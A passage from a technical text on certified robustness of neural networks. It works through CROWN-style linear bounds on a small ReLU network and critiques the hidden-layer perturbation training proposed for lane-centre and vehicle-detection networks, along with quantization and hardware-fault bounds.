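Now x₁ runs from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 2. The first neuron's pre-activation x₁ + x₂ lies in [1, 5], so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ still holds. The second neuron's pre-activation x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 3] and is unstable. Its upper line has slope 3/4, and since 3 exceeds 1, the usual rule sets α = 1:

x₁ − x₂ ≤ h₂ ≤ ¾(x₁ − x₂ + 1).

Inserting these lines gives the ranges for the second layer:

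v₁ ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≥ 2

v₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + ¾(x₁ − x₂ + 1) = 1.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.75 ≤ 6.5

v₂ ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − ¾(x₁ − x₂ + 1) = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.75 ≥ −0.5

v₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ ≤ 4

The first of these neurons is active. The second has the range [−0.5, 4] and counts as unstable, with the lines

v₂ ≤ max(0, v₂) ≤ (8/9)(v₂ + ½).

For the lower end of the output, max(0, v₂) has a negative coefficient and takes its upper line. After that, h₂ has a positive coefficient and takes its lower line:

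output ≥ 2v₁ − (8/9)(v₂ + ½)

= (10/9)h₁ + (26/9)h₂ − 4/9

≥ (10/9)(x₁ + x₂) + (26/9)(x₁ − x₂) − 4/9

= 4x₁ − (16/9)x₂ − 4/9,

which has its minimum of 0 at (1, 2). For the upper end the lines swap roles:

output ≤ 2v₁ − v₂ = h₁ + 3h₂

≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (9/4)(x₁ − x₂ + 1)

= 3.25x₁ − 1.25x₂ + 2.25,

which has its maximum of 12 at (3, 0). CROWN's output interval is thus [0, 12], compared with [−3, 16] from intervals and an exact range of [2, 12]. The upper end is already exact, because at (3, 0) both of the lines involved touch the ReLU they replace.

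### Choosing the slope

The lower end can be improved without any new kind of bound. Leave the first-layer slope α open in the final pass, and the lower bound becomes

(10/9)(x₁ + x₂) + (26/9)α(x₁ − x₂) − 4/9.

The coefficient of x₂ is (10 − 26α)/9, which changes sign at α = 5/13. When α is below 5/13, the bound's minimum over the box is at (1, 0) and equals (6 + 26α)/9. When α is above 5/13, the minimum is at (1, 2) and equals 26(1 − α)/9. The first expression rises with α and the second falls, so the best slope is 5/13. At this slope the x₂ term is zero, and the bound is (20/9)x₁ − 4/9, with a minimum of 16/9, or about 1.78.

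The usual rule does rather badly here because it minimises an area for each neuron separately, without accounting for what later layers do to the error. At (1, 2), where x₁ − x₂ = −1, the line with α = 1 allows h₂ to be −1, although a ReLU never returns a negative number, and the output multiplies this error by 26/9. Even Fast-Lin's equal slopes would give a better lower bound, about 0.70. The rule gives better bounds on large networks on average, but it can give a worse one for a single output.

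Only the final pass uses the slope 5/13. Using it for the range of v₂ as well would raise the upper end of that range from 4 to 60/13 and lower the output's lower end from 1.78 to about 1.73. Every quantity that CROWN bounds can have its own set of slopes. A real network has too many slopes to solve for by hand, but the bound is differentiable almost everywhere in the slopes, so gradient ascent can search for good ones. The search can stop at any time because every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound. However, *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) lists using an optimiser to choose the lines as one of the refinements that typically require much more computation.

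Whether raising the lower bound matters depends on the tolerance. With the label 6, the worst-case error E is still 6 because the upper end is still 12. But if the application sets separate upper and lower limits and the output must not fall below 1, the interval [16/9, 12] is enough to guarantee the lower limit, while [0, 12] is not.

### What is lost by treating neurons one at a time

The optimised lower end is still 2/9 below the true minimum, which is at (1, 1). At that point v₂ = 2, but the upper line for max(0, v₂) gives 20/9, and this excess accounts for the whole gap. The line is used only because the computed range of v₂ extends down to −0.5. The true value of v₂ is never negative on this box, so the neuron needs no line.

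The false −0.5 comes from the first layer. At the corner (1, 0), both first-layer activations equal 1 and v₂ = 0, but the upper line allows h₂ to be as large as 1.5. This line depends only on x₁ − x₂ and must hold wherever x₁ − x₂ = 1, whatever the value of x₁ + x₂. It also does not include the constraint that h₂ can never exceed h₁.

For equal slopes, Tang proves that the computed lower end falls short of the true minimum by at most a sum over the unstable neurons. Each neuron contributes the vertical distance between its two lines, −ul/(u − l), times the absolute value of its coefficient in the substitution, so a neuron with a wide range adds little error if the output hardly depends on it. With Fast-Lin's slopes, this limit is about 2.62 in the example, and the actual shortfall is 1.30.

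Better slopes cannot close the gap in the example. A stronger method would use both extreme lower lines, h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂, together with the upper line. These three inequalities bound a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU on [l, u]. Minimising the output subject to the triangles of all neurons is a linear programme, and in the example its minimum is again 16/9, at (1, 1). The linear programme for v₂ also gives the range [−0.5, 4].

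In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that this limit is general. They put CROWN, Fast-Lin and several related methods into one framework, in which each method relaxes each ReLU separately, and proved that the dual versions of the problem have the same limit. They then computed the limit for a range of networks by solving a linear programme for every hidden neuron, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

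The following table gives the percentage of test images that handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons misclassify, either unperturbed or under some allowed perturbation. An exact solver with a one-hour time limit computed the true values, and the other two columns are proven upper bounds on them.

| Training | ε | True value | Best single-neuron relaxation | Fast method |
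|---|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.2 to 5.8 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3 to 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| On linear bounds | 0.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |

The fast method is closely related to CROWN. Replacing it with the best possible method of its class removes only a modest part of the looseness for the networks trained on adversarial examples, and the network trained on linear bounds has little looseness to remove. Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the smallest perturbation that an attack could find. For normally or adversarially trained digit classifiers, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller, but they could test only ten images per data set, and some of the gap may be due to the attack.

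These results are for classifiers, but the relaxation does not depend on what the output means, so the barrier also applies to regression. Salman and colleagues note that how much the barrier matters in practice depends on the application, because some need tighter bounds than others.

### Relaxing several neurons together

The example needs only one additional inequality to become exact:

h₂ ≤ ¼(x₁ + x₂) + ¾(x₁ − x₂) = x₁ − x₂/2.

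This bound is valid on the box because its right-hand side is nonnegative there and exceeds x₁ − x₂ by x₂/2, which is also nonnegative. It gives v₂ = h₁ − h₂ ≥ 1.5x₂ ≥ 0, so the second-layer neuron is provably stable and the output equals h₁ + 3h₂. The lower line with α = 1/3 then bounds the output below by 2x₁, whose minimum is 2. The upper end stays at 12, so the interval is the exact range [2, 12].

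This inequality relates the second neuron's activation to the first neuron's pre-activation, which no single triangle can do. It also bounds one neuron in terms of both network inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) studies bounds of this type. They tighten the relaxation of an individual ReLU by including the weighted sum that feeds it, so they overcome the barrier without grouping neurons. In the paper's experiments, a fast propagation method built on these bounds outperformed the strongest possible method subject to the barrier.

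Methods that consider several neurons jointly differ in which neurons they include. An early one, k-ReLU, includes up to k unstable neurons of a layer. It would not help in the example, because the first layer has only one unstable neuron and the missing inequality links it to a stable one. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) describes the same failure for the function max(x₁, x₂) on inputs between 0 and 1, computed as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂). The triangle and k-ReLU both give an upper bound of 1.5, while a relaxation that also includes the stable neuron gives the exact value, 1. The paper cites an earlier proof that the triangle is inexact for every ReLU network that computes this maximum. A network that returns the distance to the nearer of two vehicles has the same problem, because min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b).

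Does a large enough group always suffice? Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that it does not. Their example takes two inputs between −1 and 1 and has a first hidden layer with the activations

h₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The reachable pairs (h₁, h₂) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two segments that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |h₁ − 1| + |h₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on this set. But any convex set that contains both segments also contains (1, 1), the midpoint of (2, 0) and (0, 2), where the function is 0. A layer-by-layer convex relaxation therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, even if it treats all the neurons of each layer jointly and optimally. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

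Relaxing several consecutive layers at once doesn't remove this obstacle either. Treating all the layers together is exact by definition. But if each group contains at most a fixed fraction of the layers, for any fraction below one, Mao, Zhang and Vechev insert enough identity layers between the two halves of the network that no group spans both. Such networks are artificial, and the theorem doesn't show how large the error is on trained ones, but it does rule out a convex relaxation that is exact for every network. To get exact results, a verifier must also use another method, such as splitting the problem into cases by the states of the unstable ReLUs.

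### Stopping at a hidden layer

The backward substitution can stop at a hidden layer instead of continuing to the input, and take the minimum and maximum over a box of activations computed in an earlier step. Tang uses a schedule that sets how many layers back each layer's substitution goes. If no layer substitutes back, the result is interval propagation, and if every layer substitutes back to the input, it is CROWN. A popular compromise, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the hidden layers and a full substitution only for the output.

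The example gives the following output intervals at ε = 1 with the usual slopes. The columns differ in how the ranges of the hidden neurons were obtained.

| Where the output's substitution stops | Hidden ranges from intervals | Hidden ranges from CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Second hidden layer | [−3, 16] | [0, 13] |
| First hidden layer | [−1/7, 14] | [2/3, 14] |
| Input | [−2/7, 12] | [0, 12] |

The entry [2/3, 14] uses the same substitution as before down to (10/9)h₁ + (26/9)h₂ − 4/9 for the lower end and h₁ + 3h₂ for the upper end. It then uses the box h₁ ∈ [1, 5], h₂ ∈ [0, 3] instead of the lines. The upper end of 14 requires h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 3 at the same time, but h₁ is 5 only at (3, 2) and h₂ is 3 only at (3, 0). Interval propagation loosens the bounds in this way at every layer. A partial substitution does so only at the layer where it stops, and terms in all later layers can still cancel.

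Bounding the later layers more tightly cannot recover this loss. Over the box [1, 5] × [0, 3], the true range of the remaining layers is [1, 14], so 14 is already the best upper bound that any method starting from this box can give. The lower bound of 2/3 is 4/3 below the true minimum of 2. The box accounts for 1 of that gap, and the line for the second-layer ReLU accounts for the other 1/3. Starting from the convex hull of the reachable activations instead would lose nothing in this example, but in a large network the hull has far too many faces to compute.

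Stopping early can also improve the lower bound. The bound is 2/3 when substitution stops at the first hidden layer and 0 when it continues to the input, because the box keeps h₂ non-negative, while the line with α = 1 allows negative values. (With α = 0, full substitution would also give 2/3.) Tang proves that, for equal slopes, the difference can be arbitrarily large. This can happen in networks with no biases and only non-negative weights. After the first layer, all their ReLUs are stable, and intervals are exact. Substituting back to the input adds the error of the first layer's lower lines, which can fall below zero, and every further layer with large weights multiplies that error. CROWN can also be looser than intervals on networks trained with intervals, so the effect is not confined to constructed cases.

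All of these intervals are sound, so their intersection is sound too. Tang's algorithm intersects each linear bound with the interval bound for the same neuron, so the result is never looser than the interval bound alone. In the right-hand column of the table, the intersection of all three rows is [2/3, 12].

### Networks that are not simple chains

So far, each layer has fed only the next one, but many image networks also have connections that skip layers. Researchers used to derive linear bounds by hand for each new architecture. Xu and colleagues automated this in a library called auto_LiRPA (linear relaxation based perturbation analysis). It treats a network as a graph of operations, each with its own rule for passing linear bounds to the operations that feed it. If an activation enters several later operations, the library adds up the coefficients from all of them before choosing the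 upper or lower line. Choosing earlier could select different lines for two uses of the same activation, so that the errors no longer cancel.

The library can also work forwards, carrying linear bounds in terms of the input from each operation to the next. These bounds can be looser, as the sum v₁ + v₂ in the example shows. In a backward pass, h₂ cancels before any line replaces it, leaving 2h₁ with its exact range of [2, 10]. A forward pass gives [1.5, 10.5] because it has already bounded v₁ and v₂ separately, using different lines for h₂. Xu and colleagues therefore also offer mixed modes, which get the hidden ranges from intervals or forward bounds and then bound the output with a single backward pass.

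The perturbation may enter at any node of the graph, including the network's weights, and the set of perturbations need not be a box. For example, the library bounds the effect of replacing up to a given number of words in a text with synonyms. The choice of set affects only how the final linear functions are minimized and maximized.

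## Bounds for a perturbation placed at a hidden layer

Interval propagation and linear relaxation can both start from a box at any layer. Cheng uses this freedom to leave the convolutional layers of an image network out of the bound. For each training image x, interval propagation carries the box of radius κ around the activations p(x) through the suffix only. (Cheng's layer index l̃ equals k + 1, so l̃ = 1 means a perturbation of the input itself.)

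In the example network with the cut at k = 1, the box is centred at (3, 1) with radius κ in both coordinates. For κ up to 1, the second layer's intervals are 4 ± 2κ and 2 ± 2κ, and the output interval is 6 ± 6κ. A tolerance of Δ = 3 therefore allows κ = 0.5. The suffix equals h₁ + 3h₂ on this box, so the exact range is 6 ± 4κ, and an exact method would allow κ = 0.75.

### The loss and the guarantee

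Cheng builds the output interval into training, starting from a loss that ignores errors within the tolerance. For a single output value v with label y, the error is

e(v) = max(0, (y − Δ) − v, v − (y + Δ)).

The error e is zero inside the tolerance Δ and equals the distance to the nearer limit outside it. When Δ = 0, the mean of e² over the training data is the ordinary mean squared error.

For an interval, Cheng takes each part of [L, U] that lies outside the tolerance, measures how far its midpoint is from the nearer limit, and adds up these distances. Suppose the tolerance is [−1, 4] and the output interval is [−2, 5.5]. The parts outside are [−2, −1] and [4, 5.5], whose midpoints lie 0.5 and 0.75 beyond the limits, so the cost is 1.25. The interval [5.5, 9] lies wholly outside the same tolerance, and its midpoint, 7.25, gives a cost of 3.25. A program does not have to construct these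 parts, because in every case the cost is the average of the errors at the two ends:

cost = ½(e(L) + e(U)).

For the two intervals, this gives (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25 and (1.5 + 5)/2 = 3.25. The training loss is the mean of the squared costs. Cheng suggests training with the mean squared error first, then introducing the tolerance, and finally raising κ from zero.

The loss is zero exactly when [L, U] lies within the tolerance, which is the condition for a certificate. Cheng's guarantee follows. Suppose the training loss is zero, and take any input x′ whose activations at the cut layer each differ by at most κ from those of some training input x. Then p(x′) lies in the box around p(x), so f(x′) lies in [L, U]. Since zero loss places this interval within the tolerance, f(x′) lies within Δ of the label of x.

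The guarantee requires a training loss of zero, and because the loss is a mean of squares, every training image must then have zero cost. Cheng remarks, in defending intervals against more precise methods, that the loss never approaches 0. If that is literally true, the guarantee as stated never applies. But the proof treats each training image separately, so any image with zero cost has its certificate regardless of the others. If an image has a positive cost c, neither end of its interval can exceed the tolerance by more than 2c, so every output from that box lies within Δ + 2c of the label. With a tolerance of 10 pixels and a cost of 2.5, the proven deviation is at most 15 pixels. The same calculation works for labelled images not used in training, and the share of these with zero cost would be more informative about a network than its training loss.

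Zero loss may be attainable if κ is small enough. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (Cheng, 2020) applied the method to PIXOR, a network that finds vehicles in laser-scanner data. For each cell of a grid, PIXOR returns the probability of a vehicle and six numbers for its orientation, position and size. The perturbation was placed three layers before the output. With κ = 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.01 on each of the six numbers, some networks already had zero robust loss after ordinary training. The paper does not report how many did, or how large κ could be with the loss still at zero.

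The code printed in the paper also casts doubt on these zeros. It separates positive from negative weights in two layers, as interval propagation requires, but at the output layer it computes the lower end from the lower bounds alone and the upper end from the upper bounds alone. This is valid only if that layer has no negative weights. In the example network with κ = 0.5, the second layer's intervals are [3, 5] and [1, 3], and the output weights are 2 and −1. The code's method gives a lower end of 2·3 − 1 = 5 and an upper end of 2·5 − 3 = 7, but the outputs range over [4, 8]. An interval that is too narrow can produce a zero loss where no certificate exists, so the zeros are not proofs if the experiments used the code as printed.

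### The lane-centre experiment

Cheng tested the original proposal on a network that finds the centre of the car's own lane, using TuSimple, a public data set for lane detection. A script computed each label as the average horizontal position of the left and right lane markings at a fixed height in the image, and skipped images in which it could not find both markings. Cheng duplicated the images whose lane centre lay at least 100 pixels from the middle, to give rare situations more weight. After cropping and shrinking, each image was greyscale and 320 × 128 pixels, with brightness values between −1 and 1.

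Cheng trained 20 networks from different random seeds for 30 passes over the data using mean squared error, then trained the six best for ten more passes with the robust loss. The network that the paper shows in most detail was trained with Δ = 10 pixels and κ = 0.01 at a late, fully connected layer called fc40. Average performance stayed about the same.

The robustness test used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the same step ε in the direction given by the gradient. Cheng recorded the smallest step that moved an originally perfect prediction by 80 pixels. For models 1 and 6, a large share of the images needed a bigger step after robust training, but model 2 hardly improved. Cheng counts two steps as roughly equal if they differ by less than 0.05. On a scale from −1 to 1, this is about 6 of 255 brightness levels, three times the smaller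 ε in the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, so this category may include differences that would be considered important in other work.

Cheng does not report a certified rate (how many images had an output interval within 10 pixels of the label). The attack measures something different, because it looks for a deviation eight times the tolerance, perturbs pixels instead of features, and takes a single gradient step, which can miss smaller perturbations that a longer search would find. If an image needs a larger step after retraining, the network may be more robust, or its gradient may only have become less useful for finding perturbations. The retrained networks also had ten more passes over the data than the networks they were compared with, and no control group continued training with the mean squared error, so one can't tell how much of the gain came from κ. Cheng calls the evaluation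 initial and asks for a more systematic study of Δ, κ and the choice of layer.

### Cost and precision

The experiment thus gives only weak support for placing the perturbation at a hidden layer. Cheng also argues for this placement, starting from the claim that the number of convolutional layers before the cut does not affect the time or precision of bound propagation.

The claim about computing time is correct, because the prefix needs only an ordinary forward pass and bound propagation starts at the cut. The claim about precision is also correct if precision means how wide the interval is relative to the exact range over the κ-box. In the example, the interval from the hidden layer is 1.5 times as wide as this range, compared with a factor of 2 from the input. The difference grows quickly with depth. For the random linear networks of width 100 discussed earlier, cutting so that two weight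 layers remain instead of seven reduces the factor from about 260,000 to 8.

But none of this shows that the κ-box describes how a disturbance in the camera changes the features. The calculation omits the prefix only because someone chose κ by hand, and converting κ into an input radius requires including the prefix again.

Cheng adds that a smaller κ can compensate for the imprecision of intervals. A smaller κ narrows the interval, but the certificate then covers fewer perturbations. In the example, the interval remains 1.5 times as wide as the exact range when κ shrinks, so using intervals gives a certified radius of 0.5 where 0.75 would be correct.

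### Global image changes and feature collisions

The other part of the argument is that a small box around the features, unlike one around the pixels, can cover changes to the whole image, such as rotations, if the features hardly move. The guarantee places no limit on the distance between x and x′ in pixels.

The certificate requires the features to stay within κ, which has to be shown separately. For a single distorted image, the check takes a forward pass through the prefix. Continuing that pass through the suffix gives the output itself with little extra computation, so the certificate saves almost no work. It would be more useful for a whole family of images, such as all rotations by up to two degrees, but then the proof has to bound the prefix's output over the whole family. Cheng does not carry out such a proof or measure how far any distortion moves the features.

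The earlier caveat that the correct answer must stay the same also applies here. When the road in the image shifts sideways by 50 pixels, so does the lane centre. If the features still stayed within κ, the guarantee would keep the output within 10 pixels of the old label, and the prediction would be wrong by at least 40 pixels. Two inputs collide when they have the same features. Every suffix then returns the same output for both, and any bound that starts at the cut layer is the same for both, even if they show different scenes with different correct answers.

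If the cut layer is narrower than the input, collisions are unavoidable. The lane-centre images have 40,960 pixels. Suppose fc40 has 40 neurons, as its name suggests. As long as no ReLU in the prefix switches state, the features are a linear function of the image plus a constant, so the image can change in at least 40,920 independent directions without affecting them. Most of these changes are probably patterns that no camera would record. ReLUs cause further collisions by setting negative values to zero. In the example network, the inputs (1, 1), (0, 2) and (−9, 11) all have the features (2, 0) and the output 2. A certificate around (2, 0) therefore covers inputs that are arbitrarily far apart, even with κ = 0.

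Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, found signs of such collisions in an Audi network that computes the next waypoint and orientation for a car to follow. They trained additional classifiers to recognise properties of the scene from activations close to the output. The classifier for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. Their explanation is that a network with a very large input and a small output tends to discard information unrelated to that output. The classifier's failure suggests that a small box at a late layer may contain the features of scenes both with and without a car in the next lane, though it doesn't prove that the features of any two scenes coincide. Such an overlap could be dangerous if the waypoint leads into the next lane, but would do no harm in a network that only locates the lane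 centre.

### Activations that no input produces

A κ-box can also contain points that no input can produce. Suppose the first layer of the example network has a third neuron that computes max(0, x₁). The features at (2, 1) are then (3, 1, 2). Wherever all three neurons are active, h₃ = (h₁ + h₂)/2, because the sum and the difference of the inputs add up to 2x₁. For κ < 1, all activations in the box are positive, so inputs can produce only the points in the box that lie on this plane.

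The suffix can behave badly on this unreachable part without affecting a single prediction nearby. Add the term

10·max(0, (h₁ + h₂)/2 − h₃)

to the output. It is zero for every input with x₁ ≥ |x₂|, so the network returns the same values there as before. At the corner (3 + κ, 1 + κ, 2 − κ) of the feature box, however, the term equals 20κ. The exact range over the box is now [6 − 4κ, 6 + 24κ], and the largest radius that meets the tolerance of 3 falls from 0.75 to 0.125, even with a perfect verifier.

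When the disturbance enters through the input, unreachable activations make a bound looser but never unsound. The box can easily be tightened by cutting it off at zero, since a ReLU cannot return a negative number. Most other dependencies between neurons are harder to describe. Cheng and colleagues used a box built from each neuron's lowest and highest values over the training data, which is valid in operation only with a runtime monitor. They report that such boxes can hugely over-approximate and were often not enough for meaningful verification. In some cases they therefore also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons, which removes corners where one neuron is high and the next is low. The resulting set is smaller but no longer a box with a single radius κ.

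### The missing scale

The size of κ has no meaning by itself. For any positive number c, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z), so a network can have larger activations in one layer and smaller weights in the next without any change in its output. Multiply the example's first-layer weights by 10 and divide its second-layer weights by 10:

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Features at (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (30, 10) |
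| Second-layer intervals | 4 ± 2κ, 2 ± 2κ | 4 ± 0.2κ, 2 ± 0.2κ |
| Output interval | 6 ± 6κ | 6 ± 0.6κ |
| Largest κ for Δ = 3 | 0.5 | 5 |

Both networks compute the same function of the input, so they are equally robust to any change in the image, but one has a certified feature radius ten times the other's. A factor of 1,000 would raise that radius to 500. (If the first layer has biases, they must be multiplied by the same factor as its weights.) An input radius cannot be inflated this way because the units of the image are fixed.

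Rescaling a single neuron also changes the shape of the box. If only the first neuron's activation is multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10, the output interval is 6 ± 3.3κ, and the largest κ is about 0.91. In the original units, the second neuron can then move by up to 0.91 within the box, but the first by only 0.091.

Comparing values of κ between networks, between layers, or even before and after training therefore requires knowing the size of the activations. Cheng does not give this size for the lane-centre network, so a radius of 0.01 at fc40 could be large or negligible. The same applies to the radius of 0.001 at which some of the vehicle detectors had zero loss.

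When κ is fixed during training, the optimiser can also lower the robust loss without making the network more robust to input changes, by enlarging the prefix weights and shrinking the suffix weights. The detector in Cheng's later paper can use batch normalisation just before the cut, which gives each feature a standard spread but usually then multiplies it by a learned factor. Unless that factor is fixed, the optimiser can still rescale the features. Pure rescaling doesn't affect the FGSM test, which measures its steps in pixels, so the gains of models 1 and 6 must have another cause.

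A better convention would be to state κ for each neuron as a multiple of the spread of its activations over the data. Rescaling a neuron multiplies the spread and the allowed movement by the same factor, so the multiple does not change. This makes the numbers comparable, but we would still not know how large a multiple a real disturbance would reach.

### Disturbances that begin inside the network

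Some disturbances arise at a hidden layer, and their physical size then determines κ. The clearest case is quantization, which many devices use to save memory and power. It rounds each activation to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, which moves the activation by at most half a step. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds the resulting difference between the original and the quantized output. It represents activations by zonotopes, sets in which each activation is a weighted sum of shared noise terms, so that dependent errors can cancel as they do in linear relaxation. The method was tested on ACAS Xu, a standard set of benchmark networks for aircraft collision avoidance. At the two smallest input radii, the more precise of its two variants reduced the average width of the error bounds by about 70 to 85 per cent compared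 with an earlier symbolic method. At larger radii, the earlier method gave tighter bounds.

A single κ-box is not enough because every hidden layer rounds. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) treats each rounding as a perturbation at its own layer and adds up the errors that reach the output. In the example network with step q, rounding in the first layer adds 6·q/2 = 3q to the output radius, and rounding in the second adds 3·q/2 = 1.5q. The total is 4.5q, so a tolerance of 3 allows steps up to 2/3. Rounding to whole numbers (q = 1) would just meet this tolerance if only the first layer rounded, but it exceeds the tolerance when both layers round.

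If the step is fixed and the rescaling described above makes the first layer's activations ten times as large, their rounding errors matter only a tenth as much. But the device clips activations beyond the largest number the format can store, and the error can then be much larger than half a step. Debbas and colleagues bound rounding and clipping together, because handling them one after the other gives looser bounds.

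A bound on errors in the weights also gives a feature radius. If each weight of a layer changes by at most w, each pre-activation changes by at most w times the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs. For the first layer of the example with w = 0.1, this gives κ = 0.1·(2 + 1) = 0.3 and an output within 6 ± 1.8. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, use this step to bound the effect of simultaneous changes to inputs and weights. From the perturbed layer on, their bound multiplies the error at each layer by the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. In experiments with digit classifiers, networks trained only against input perturbations were about as vulnerable to weight perturbations as ordinary networks, or more so, which suggests that a certificate for the input can't replace one that covers errors inside the network.

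Hardware faults fit the κ-box much less well. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of a memory error that flips one bit of a number stored in the 16-bit format bfloat16. A flip in the digits (the mantissa) changes the value by at most half its size, and a flip of the sign changes it by twice its size, but a flip of the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In the example, a mantissa flip can raise the second feature from 1 to 1.5, which moves the output from 6 to 7.5. Flipping the highest exponent bit of the same feature makes it infinite, which no finite κ can cover.

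Error correction can restore a finite bound. Ko and colleagues use the redundant bits in graphics processor memory to protect a short code for each value's numerical range. When a fault moves a value out of its range, the memory controller replaces it with a representative value from the correct range. The remaining error is at most the width of that range, which could serve as κ, although the width differs between ranges. One version of the scheme corrects at most two such faults in each 32-byte block.

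Faults in the arithmetic units escape this kind of protection. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes how a fault can flip a bit of a 32-bit sum inside a graphics processor. The memory's error correction can't detect this, because the sum is already wrong when it is stored. The paper also cites experiments in which radiation corrupted rectangular blocks of outputs. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of faults in a graphics processor's logic gates, which took more than three million simulator hours. The corrupted values included infinities, zeros and NaN, the marker for an undefined result. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. NaN lies in no interval, so a system would need a separate check for it. A value that drops to zero changes by its own size. In the example, setting the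 second feature to zero gives an output of 3, which is just acceptable, while setting the first to zero gives 2, which is not.

*TrainSDC* (2026) injects errors into a language model's hidden activations by corrupting the outputs of individual modules during training, then measures how far the training loss deviates. These measurements show the effect of the faults tested but do not bound the effect of other faults.

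A fault may change a few activations by a large amount, but a κ-box allows only small changes to each activation. A more suitable set would let a limited number of activations take any value within a clipped range. In a small network, even one such fault can push the output outside the tolerance. If the hardware clips the example's two first-layer features to [0, 4] and one of them takes an arbitrary value in this range, the output can be anything from 2 to 14, while the upper limit of the tolerance is 9.

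## What a hidden-layer bound guarantees about inputs

A disturbance in a camera image reaches the cut layer only through the prefix. A certificate for the κ-box therefore covers the disturbance only if the prefix keeps the features inside that box. Suppose that every x′ in the ε-box around x satisfies

|p(x′)ᵢ − p(x)ᵢ| ≤ κ for every feature i.

If the prefix p maps the ε-box into the κ-box, a certificate for κ is also a certificate for ε. For any x′ in the ε-box, the features p(x′) lie in the κ-box, and the suffix s maps every point of the κ-box into [L, U]. Since f(x′) = s(p(x′)), the output lies in [L, U] and therefore within Δ of the label. The lane-centre network came with a κ of 0.01 but no bound on its prefix, so the corresponding ε is unknown.

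The reverse does not hold, because the activations at which the suffix's output leaves the tolerance may come only from inputs outside the ε-box, or from no input at all.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes the general pattern, called assume-guarantee reasoning. One component has a property P as long as an assumption A holds, and a separate argument establishes A for the other component. Here P is the tolerance on the output, and A is that the features stay in a known set. An engineer can prove A for the prefix, monitor it in operation, or choose an architecture in which A always holds.

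### Bounding the prefix

The smallest κ that meets the condition is the largest distance any feature can move while the input stays in the ε-box. Finding it exactly is a separate verification problem, but any upper bound on it also meets the condition.

Interval propagation gives such a bound directly. It carries the ε-box through the prefix and returns an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] for each feature, from which

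κ = maxᵢ max(uᵢ − p(x)ᵢ, p(x)ᵢ − lᵢ).

Both ends of each interval matter because a ReLU can shift the midpoint away from p(x)ᵢ. In the example network with the cut at k = 1 and ε = 1, the features at (2, 1) are 3 and 1, and their intervals are [1, 5] and [0, 3]. The second feature can rise by 2 but fall only by 1, so κ = 2. The same calculation gives κ = 2ε for any other ε.

Linear relaxation works the same way, with each feature taking the place of the output in CROWN's backward substitution. It doesn't improve on intervals at k = 1, where they are already exact. At k = 2, intervals allow each feature to move by 4ε, while the linear bounds give 2ε for ε up to 0.5, because the second-layer features in that range are 2x₁ and 2x₂.

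A Lipschitz constant gives the coarsest of the usual bounds. One such constant is the product of the layers' largest row sums of absolute weights, which was already used for weight errors. Multiplying it by ε gives a valid κ. In the example each row sum is 2, so κ is 2ε at k = 1 and 4ε at k = 2. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the width of an interval bound grows by at most such a product of weight norms, so intervals are at least as tight. The product is valid at every input, however, so it needs to be calculated only once for all images.

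The Lipschitz constant has to use the same measure of distance as the box. Many published constants use Euclidean distance, and the corners of a box of radius ε in d dimensions are ε√d from its centre. A lane-centre image has 40,960 pixels, so √d is about 202, and κ would have to be about 202 times the constant times ε.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*, obtain a tighter bound that also holds at every input. They follow the original and the perturbed activations together and bound the difference between them. If a pre-activation changes by δ, the ReLU's output changes by an amount between 0 and δ, whatever the starting value was. With δ known to lie in [l, u], where l < 0 < u, two lines enclose this amount:

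upper line: u(δ − l)/(u − l)

lower line: −l(δ − u)/(u − l)

(The paper prints the two the other way round, which must be an error because the lower bound would then be positive at δ = 0.) Substituting these lines backwards lets terms of opposite sign cancel, as in CROWN. In the example cut at k = 2, the method gives κ = 3ε for every input, compared with 4ε from the product of row sums and 2ε from linear bounds computed around (2, 1) alone. The bound is larger than 2ε because the starting value is unknown, so no ReLU counts as stable. Wang and colleagues bound the change in a whole network's output, and they tested networks with 1,400 to more than 10,000 hidden neurons. The same method applies to the prefix, which is a smaller network.

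### Why a cut never tightens an interval bound

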